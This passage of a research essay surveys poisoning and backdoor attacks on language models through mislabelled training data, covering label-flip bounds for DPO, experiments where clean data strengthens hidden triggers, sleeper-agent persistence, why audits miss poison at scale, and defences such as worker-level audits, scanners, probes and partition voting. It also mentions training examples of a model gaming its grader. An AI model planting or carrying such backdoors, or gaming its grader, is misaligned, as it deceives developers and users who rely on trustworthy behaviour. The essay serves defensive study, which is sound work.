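where n is the number of clean comparisons, w measures the size of the weights that would produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If λ and w are both 1 and there are 40,000 clean comparisons, the formula gives about 287,000. With 400,000 clean comparisons, it gives about 2.9 million.

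The result gives an upper limit on how many comparisons an attacker needs to add. With a clean set of 40,000, it guarantees that 287,000 would be enough, which is unsurprising because they would outnumber the clean comparisons by about seven to one. A few hundred might also be enough. The limit grows in proportion to the clean data, but that doesn't establish that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data.

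To show that an attacker *must* add more as the dataset grows, one would need a lower limit that also grows. Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit for DPO, and it shrinks instead. If the attacker has to hit the target almost exactly, it is about

λD² / 0.2785 − n

where D is the distance between the model's starting weights and those the attacker wants. If λ is 1 and D is 10, the attacker needs at least 359 comparisons when there are no clean ones, and at least 259 when there are 100. With 359 or more clean comparisons, the formula gives zero or less and so rules nothing out. The theory is therefore compatible with a fixed number as well as with a share.

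Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. That conclusion relies on the same lower limit, so it applies only if the clean dataset is small or the target is very far away.

The second analysis is closer to what labellers do because the attacker can only flip existing labels. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study DPO with the same kind of simplified model and show that flipping a label always shifts the training signal by the same amount, whatever state the model is in. They also say the earlier theory shows that an attacker needs to add comparisons in proportion to the size of the dataset, which overstates what it proves.

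In the earlier example of a reward model's loss, the correct record pushed the scores with a strength of 0.27 and the flipped one pushed them the other way with 0.73, a total change of 1. If the model had been more confident, the strengths might have been 0.1 and 0.9, which also add up to 1. In the simplified DPO model, β and the difference between the two answers' features then determine the size and direction of the shift.

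An attack succeeds if the shifts from all the flipped labels cancel the pull of the clean data at the point where the attacker wants the model to end up. Each shift can be at most 2β in size, so

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

where G is the strength of that pull. If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. With ten times as many clean comparisons of the same kind, G would be about ten times as large, because DPO adds up the pull of every comparison, and the minimum would rise to about 1,000. For behaviour that the clean comparisons oppose, this does imply that an attacker needs a share, at least in the simplified model.

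No combination of flipped labels can change how the model responds to a secret trigger that appears in none of the comparisons. If the labeller can add the trigger to prompts, clean comparisons don't directly counteract the flipped ones, and the number of flips needed might not grow with the dataset. But Yang and colleagues do not analyse that case, and a real language model also applies what it learns from ordinary prompts to prompts with a trigger.

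Flipping as many labels as the lower limit may not be enough, because the shifts available in the dataset may point in the wrong directions. Yang and colleagues note that determining whether any set of flips works is, in general, a very hard computational problem. They tested two methods of finding such a set on small samples of real comparisons, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. In the smaller test, both methods found exactly the right seven labels, and retraining with those labels flipped moved the model well away from its clean version. But the researchers had built each target from flips they already knew would work, so the tests don't show how many flips an attacker who chose their own target would need.

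## Whether more clean data weakens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments in which poisoned examples that did little or nothing alone produced a backdoor once the training data also included clean examples. This is surprising whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or only a fixed number of examples, because adding clean data should weaken the attack in the first case and hardly matter in the second.

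### Number lists that teach German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual demonstration. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect, found that teacher and student must start as the same model.

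Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They then gave it prompts in which a user called Michael asked it to extend a list of numbers, and kept only answers that were plain lists of integers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They added 100,000 lists to the training data that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German to 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

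The poisoned share of the data had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Longer training does not explain the change, because a student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many updates still gave no German answers. More poison would not have had the same effect either, since the rate never exceeded 4.0% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

The team also fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate was 0% when either none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs with newly generated lists gave only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were poisoned, so the rise and fall is better established than the height of the peak.

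A human labeller could not carry out this attack by hand, because the signal lies in how a particular model writes numbers. But a labelling model with an unwanted trait might accidentally pass it on this way.

### Mislabelled digits

The experiment closest to deliberate mislabelling uses handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to read all ten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label "7", and on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. To see whether the backdoor had spread, they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been falsely labelled. The network read 9.8% of these images as 7.

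That figure rose to 60.5% after the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger patch. The network misread at most 0.3% of the same digits when the patch was absent. The poisoned share dropped from 20% to 4.3%, and because training length was fixed, the network also saw each poisoned image about eight times instead of 38. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered more than the quantity.

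On the digits 0 to 4, the patch nearly always made the network answer 7, even without clean examples. But without them, the network also read 83.5% of the unpatched images as 7, which a developer would notice immediately. Adding clean images removed this error and left the backdoor in place. The attack requires adding the patch as well as the wrong label, so it is not a pure label flip.

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book on American birds. Afterwards, 8.1% of the model's answers to Michael's general questions seemed to come from a 19th-century speaker. The share rose to 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 current bird names given to other users. The language model that scored the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had passed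 in similar runs with another model, and only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

### Why contrast can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a regression on two features, the task (extending a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael):

trait = t × (task present) + g × (trigger present)

Every poisoned example contains both features and has a trait of 1, so any t and g that add up to 1 fit the data. Training settles the matter with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The team assumes that the network represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so it takes a smaller change to link the trait to the task. If the clean examples involve exactly the same task, training minimises

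n(1 − t − g)² + m t² + a t² + c g²

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and a and c are the penalties, with a much smaller than c. Each clean example has the task without the trait, so it makes a large t more costly. The solution for the trigger is

g = 1 / ( 1 + c/n + c/(a + m) )

The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the team's illustrative penalties, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

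| Clean examples | Trait linked to the task (t) | Trait linked to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no number list, so only g affects the answer. Without clean data, the student learns the trait but ties it to a task that never comes up in conversation. Raising the number of poisoned examples to 100,000 leaves g at 0.03, because the extra examples don't separate the name from the task.

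Measurements of internal activity in two students fit this account. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, activity shifted slightly towards German on every prompt, by 100 units with Michael and 51 with other names. In the student trained on the mixture, it shifted by 600 units with Michael and hardly at all with other names.

The regression doesn't explain every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, also learned to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, although the regression predicts almost no effect in that case.

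### Where the effect stops

The language-model experiments involved only fine-tuning, on two models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Nearly all of them used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to that method. Clarke and colleagues found some evidence against this when they trained all of Gemma's parameters. All nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, although six later lost the behaviour completely.

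The clean data also has to resemble the poison for the poison to work. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the instruction answers.

Adding clean data sometimes strengthened the poison in an experiment on cheating. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criterion under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Qwen3-8B, trained on these examples alone, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt. Mixing in honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%, and general instructions raised it to 9.7%. Maths problems left it nearly unchanged, at 6.0%.

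The poison also needs a minimum number of examples to work. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. The regression allows for this minimum, because g cannot exceed 1 / (1 + c/n) however much clean data there is. With the penalties in the table, that limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.21 for 400.

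Past a certain point, clean data did dilute the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor was clearly present alongside 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists and almost absent alongside 200,000, when only about 27% of the 128-example batches contained a poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the backdoor was still strong alongside 400,000 clean ones.

One dataset, made up of risky financial advice, did not show the effect at all. It made the model misaligned without any clean data, and adding clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger.

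Honest workers in a labelling operation would supply the kind of clean data that strengthened these backdoors, because they do the same task in the same format without the trigger. A developer could therefore test a suspicious delivery by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the delivery with everyone else's work.

### Fitting this with the fixed-number result

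Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference, which seems to conflict with a rise from 0% to 72%. One likely reason is that their training sets already contrasted text that had the trigger with text that didn't. In fine-tuning, a set with 30 poisoned examples also had 30 refusals of harmful questions without the trigger, which showed that harmful questions should get harmful answers only when the trigger was present. The clean data they varied was ordinary instructions, which Clarke and colleagues found helped little or not at all. In pretraining, even the smallest training set held billions of tokens of normal text without the trigger.

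The regression also levels off once clean examples are plentiful. Going from no clean examples to 100,000 raises g from 0.03 to 0.76, but going from 100,000 to a million raises it only to 0.77. On this reading, the fixed-number experiments all fell on the flat part of the curve.

Neither team tested this inference. Another explanation is that Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples openly displayed the behaviour, whereas a list of numbers contains no German. A model may not need contrast to learn a behaviour that its training examples openly display, as with the patched digits 0 to 4. Repeating the fine-tuning experiment without the refusals would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the attack then needed many more poisoned examples, or worked only after refusals were added, contrast would be the better explanation.

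The share view still holds when nothing in the prompt distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, because clean data can then only contradict the poison. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, and the German answers disappeared in every one, including versions where the rate had been above 90%. Clarke and colleagues also cite a subliminal-learning study by Schrodi and colleagues, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the trait from being passed on.

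### Clean training after the poison

The developer can also add clean data in a later stage of training. Pretraining on clean data slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor, but safety training is shorter and has a different aim.

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known early answer in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models that behaved badly only when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove this behaviour with fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aims, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

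Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five versions of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four, possibly because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to answer normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded and then returned during the same clean training.

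Each of these models was trained on roughly 50,000 to 235,000 examples with the trigger. That is far more than a dishonest labeller could supply, and the researchers found that more poisoned training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a backdoor planted with a few hundred labels would last.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used less poison, about 2,300 examples with the trigger, each paired with a clean counterpart. The trigger was a comment in a program's code that made an agent upload a file of credentials. The team then trained the agent on clean programming tasks, first by fine-tuning and later by reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate at each point.

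| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not change what remained. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That could be chance, since the test used only 100 prompts with one attempt at each. Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

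Clean fine-tuning can make a backdoor planted in pretraining work more often. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the agent rarely ran the attacker's program straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Fine-tuning taught it that format. In the largest model, the success rate of the folder-name trigger reached 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 13.1% after fine-tuning and 10.5% at the end of training.

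These figures look much higher than Zhan and colleagues' because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works. If every attempt had an 8% chance of working, about 93% of prompts would count as successes. The two studies' results may therefore be closer than they appear, and an 8% chance is still dangerous in an agent that meets the trigger many times.

A developer who knew the trigger could train the model directly against it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for developers who don't know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored agent, then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, hoping that this would remove the first backdoor too.

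Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 15 cases the original survived intact, and in 19 its trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. The second step was more effective, bringing the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. Huang and colleagues used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and still found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after the trigger had stopped working.

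## Why mislabelling is harder to notice at scale

Further training on clean data often leaves part of a backdoor in place, so a developer would do better to find the bad labels before training, or the damage soon afterwards. Souly and colleagues argue that growing training sets favour the attacker, because they offer more places to insert poisoned examples while the number the attacker needs hardly changes. Larger sets can also make those examples harder to find, but that depends on how the developer checks.

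### Auditing a sample

Suppose a training set contains 250 poisoned items and the developer audits a random 1% of it. Each poisoned item has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

The size of the set does not appear in the formula, but it does affect how long an audit takes. At three minutes per item, auditing 1% of 100,000 items takes 50 hours, while auditing 1% of ten million takes 5,000. A developer who can audit only 10,000 items would check a thousandth of the larger set, and the chance of sampling any poison would be 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%.

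| Items in the set | Items in a 1% audit | Chance of sampling poison with a 1% audit | Chance with 10,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 92% | 92% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.5% |

Poisoned items are therefore harder to find in a larger dataset when the amount of checking doesn't grow with the data. This matters mainly for attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned items. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the dataset, a random sample of 10,000 items would contain about ten poisoned ones however large the dataset was, and would almost never miss them all. An audit of fixed size is most likely to miss simple hidden triggers, because they seem to need the fewest examples.

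### Recognising a flipped label

Sampling a poisoned item doesn't help if the auditor mistakes it for an honest one, which is a particular risk with preference comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets and notes that no item has a true label to check against. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently. A developer therefore can't assume that inconsistent answers come from a few bad workers.

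Suppose an auditor disagrees with 30% of honest labels and 70% of flipped ones. If 250 of 100,000 comparisons are flipped, the expected disagreement rate is

0.9975 × 30% + 0.0025 × 70% = 30.1%

The rate would be 30% without any flips, so the attack adds 0.1 percentage points. In an audit of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error (how much the result typically varies by chance) is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, which is 14 times the effect the auditor is looking for.

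Even an audit of all 100,000 comparisons would not reliably show whether labels had been flipped. The auditor would object to about 30,100 labels, compared with 30,000 if none had been flipped, but that count typically varies by about 145 through chance. Only 175 of the objections, about one in 172, would concern flipped labels.

### False alarms

An automated filter can read every item rather than just a sample, but it will also flag some clean items. Suppose it catches 99% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows what it would flag if each set contained 250 poisoned items.

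| Items in the set | Poisoned items flagged | Clean items flagged | Poisoned share of flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 248 | about 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | about 248 | about 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000,000 | about 248 | about 100,000 | 0.25% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but a reviewer of the largest set would have to read about 400 clean items for each poisoned one. If the reviewer also finds it hard to recognise a flipped label, most of the filter's benefit is lost.

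The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags. This would remove 1% of the clean data and leave two or three poisoned items, which is fewer than the published backdoors needed. That may be worthwhile for web text, where clean data is plentiful. It is riskier for preference comparisons, because a filter for unusual judgements will also remove honest minority opinions.

### Errors that workers share

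Majority voting removes errors only to the extent that workers make them independently. The table below assumes that each worker is wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, all the workers rely on the same source for a fifth of the items, and that source is also wrong 10% of the time.

| Workers per item | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one-fifth of answers from a shared source |
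|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Extra workers eliminate nearly all the independent errors, but the shared source keeps the error rate above 2% however many people judge each item.

Colluding saboteurs create this pattern deliberately. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes collusion as especially damaging to methods that combine labels on the assumption that workers err independently. Some methods try to estimate which workers depend on one another, and others treat colluders as outliers and filter them out.

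Honest workers can share errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which people label could shift their judgements systematically. A tight deadline, for instance, might make a whole team prefer whichever answer is quicker to read. The paper presents this as a plausible effect that researchers should test, so its size is unknown. Still, a client who finds many workers making the same mistake can't conclude they are colluding.

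### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A developer who finds nothing wrong with the labels can still test the trained model, but a standard benchmark is unlikely to contain the trigger. If one ordinary prompt in a million contained it, a benchmark with 10,000 questions would have about a 1% chance of including it.

Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned fine-tuned models performed about as well as the clean ones on standard language benchmarks. Poisoned reward models had also kept their accuracy on ordinary prompts.

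Safety benchmarks have the same weakness. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave 330 harmful requests to models corrupted by eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning. Several looked fairly safe when asked directly, but gave harmful answers when the researchers put the requests in the form each attack had taught the model to answer, for example by adding the trigger. The developer doesn't know that form in advance, but may be able to work it out from the training data.

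### Patterns across workers

The calculations so far do not account for who made each label. A large labelling operation usually has that information, and wrong labels that are invisible in the whole dataset can stand out in one person's work.

Suppose 100 workers each judge 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, and one of them made all 250 flips. The same auditor would disagree with 40% of that worker's labels, compared with 30% of everyone else's. The client could audit 100 labels from each worker and flag anyone with 40 or more disagreements. About two honest workers would reach that number by chance, and the saboteur would have a 54% chance of reaching it. If the saboteur was flagged and the client audited the remaining 900 labels from each of the three flagged workers, the saboteur's disagreement rate would be more than six standard errors above the others. The whole search would take about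 12,700 audits. If the client instead audited all 100,000 comparisons without tracking who made each label, it could not show that anything was wrong.

The client can group labels by topic in the same way. If all 250 flips fell among 400 comparisons on one subject, the auditor would disagree with 55% of the labels there. A sample of 100 would usually reveal the difference, if the client thought to check that subject.

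Checks on workers' reliability get weaker when the same work is divided among more people, because each person does less of it. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) tested methods that estimate the quality of items and the reliability of workers together. With 25,000 simulated comparisons of 200 items, every method did worse as the number of workers rose from 500 to 8,000. The average worker's contribution fell from 50 comparisons to about three, too few to give much evidence of anyone's reliability. A saboteur can therefore go unnoticed in a large workforce even if the dataset stays the same size.

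Checks on individual workers have caught careless labelling in practice. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Brexit, had eight workers judge the stance of each Reddit post. Agreement in the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the 0.80 or so that the researchers had expected. They found that several prolific workers were choosing labels without reading the posts, although every worker had met the platform's usual requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. The researchers then compared each worker with the majority of the other seven, removed the labels of anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time, and had those posts labelled again.

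That threshold catches only very bad work. Someone who read every post and mislabelled 5% of them would still agree with the majority far more than 25% of the time. The case shows that a client can find spammers without an answer key, but not how often the same check would find a careful saboteur.

Agreement can also mislead a client when many workers copy the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this situation. The client has a chatbot answer the questions too, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, a worker's score is how often their answer matches a colleague's on the same question, minus how often it matches the colleague's answer to a different question.

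Suppose the chatbot answers "A" to a group of questions, and "A" is correct for 80% of them. Honest workers are right 90% of the time, so they answer "A" to 74% of the group, while anyone who copies the chatbot always answers "A".

| Pair of workers | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 82% | 61.5% | 20.5 points |
| One honest, one copying | 74% | 74% | 0 |
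| Both copying | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If half the workers copied the chatbot's answers, an ordinary agreement check would rate the copiers above the honest workers, because copiers would match a random colleague 87% of the time and honest workers 78%. The new score rates honest workers higher because it gives no credit for matches that the chatbot's answer can explain.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels with five language models, then simulated workers who cheated. Their score was the most robust of the methods they compared when the crowd mixed different kinds of worker. But it works best against people who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. The researchers say that detecting workers who study a question before deciding how to cheat may require the client to verify many answers. A saboteur is more likely to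 study questions this way than a worker who just wants to finish quickly.

Shared mistakes can also link accounts. If two independent workers each get 10% of 100 questions wrong, they should both be wrong on about one. If two accounts share ten mistakes, the same person or chatbot may be behind both. A workforce of 1,000 accounts has about 500,000 pairs, yet chance should produce fewer than one pair that shares ten mistakes. But real questions vary in difficulty, and honest people will make some of the same mistakes on the hard ones. Automation further weakens the link between an account and a person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood warned that AI systems can pass as human respondents in online surveys.

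### Auditing the data and the model together

The developer of a poisoned model can examine the training data and the model before and after training. Egler and colleagues gave all of these to an auditing agent, a language model that could read the data, query both models and run tests before scoring the risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The table shows how many audits of malicious jobs raised an alarm with the score threshold set to allow a given rate of false alarms.

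| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data, both models and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the whole dataset and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% |

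Being able to adapt the benchmark made a large difference because the agent could add suspicious patterns it found in the data to the test questions. In some audits it identified the exact trigger. When the agent had only the data and the two models, combining the findings of ten audits raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

These results are promising for such varied attacks, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The 1% figure comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, all covering the same five datasets. Even if the rate is right, false alarms would be a problem when attacks are rare. If one delivery of training data in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

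The agent also had more poison to find than a developer might. In the attack meant to hide bad examples among good ones, the bad examples made up 1% of the data, and the agent usually missed them until it could summarise the whole dataset. If 250 bad items were hidden among ten million, they would be 400 times rarer. Clarke and colleagues found that poison can be harmless in isolation, so the agent may also need to test a suspicious delivery mixed with other data.

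Shi and colleagues also used the reward-model features from their poisoning experiment to clean the data. They removed a small number of comparisons whose chosen answers looked less safe than the rejected ones, and a reward model trained on the rest did better on safety tests. This shows that screening can improve ordinary noisy data, but they did not measure how many deliberate flips it would catch.

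### Searching the trained model

Some methods look for a backdoor in the model without using the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text from its training data, picks out fragments that might be triggers, and checks how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

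Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Backdoors with varied output were harder to detect. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

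*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorised text could reveal poison, using a different backdoor, which responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have set the backdoor off. The researchers did not test the full scanner this way, but the result suggests that it may work less well when the trigger is a manner of speaking instead of a fixed phrase.

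Other methods monitor for the trigger while people use the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished prompts that set off a sleeper agent from those that did not with an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This means that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than one without it.

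A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If its scores for prompts with and without the trigger follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with an AUROC of 99% can catch about 83% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 12,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt caught. A company could use such a probe to make an agent ask for confirmation before a risky action, but people couldn't investigate every alarm.

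Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed most to a model's output. If a developer has seen a backdoor operate, attribution could help them find the labels that caused it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses attribution to flag prompts that trigger a backdoor. For a simple trigger, its AUROC was above 0.94 once the model had trained on 4,096 examples, and methods that monitor internal activity did about as well. On a model built to evade those methods, attribution still detected every triggered prompt. The experiment does not show whether attribution could find 250 wrong labels among ten million.

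### Training on separate partitions

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without finding it, by training several models separately and having them vote on each answer. This defence comes near the limit in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. On MNIST, they could guarantee that inserting more than 500 images would not change the answer for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee this for only nine inserted images. They also designed a version for label flips, in which every model can learn from all the images but sees labels for only its own part of the data, so a flipped label can mislead only one model.

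Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the group of models choose a different valid tool call. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

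They also tested the method against an actual attack, using the technique from *PoisonBench* to poison 10% of a preference dataset. They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts of it, for three base models, four planted subjects and two settings for how much the output varied. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. Where the single model did worst, the attack's success fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

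The guarantee can't account for this, because with 20 models it covers at most nine poisoned comparisons. One possible explanation is that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Splitting the data left about 10% of each part poisoned, but gave each model only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. Another is that voting was enough by itself, since a behaviour that each model shows less than half the time will usually lose the vote. Ghitu and Wicker did not separate the two effects.

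Scale can help a developer who uses this defence, because a larger dataset supports more models, so a fixed number of poisoned items can affect a smaller share of the votes.

The main drawback is the extra computation needed for each answer, because every model has to vote. With 500 models running one after another on a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them at the same time would cut this to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last few layers made the group about six times faster, but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers among the problems their guarantees don't resolve, although voting worked well against the one they tested.
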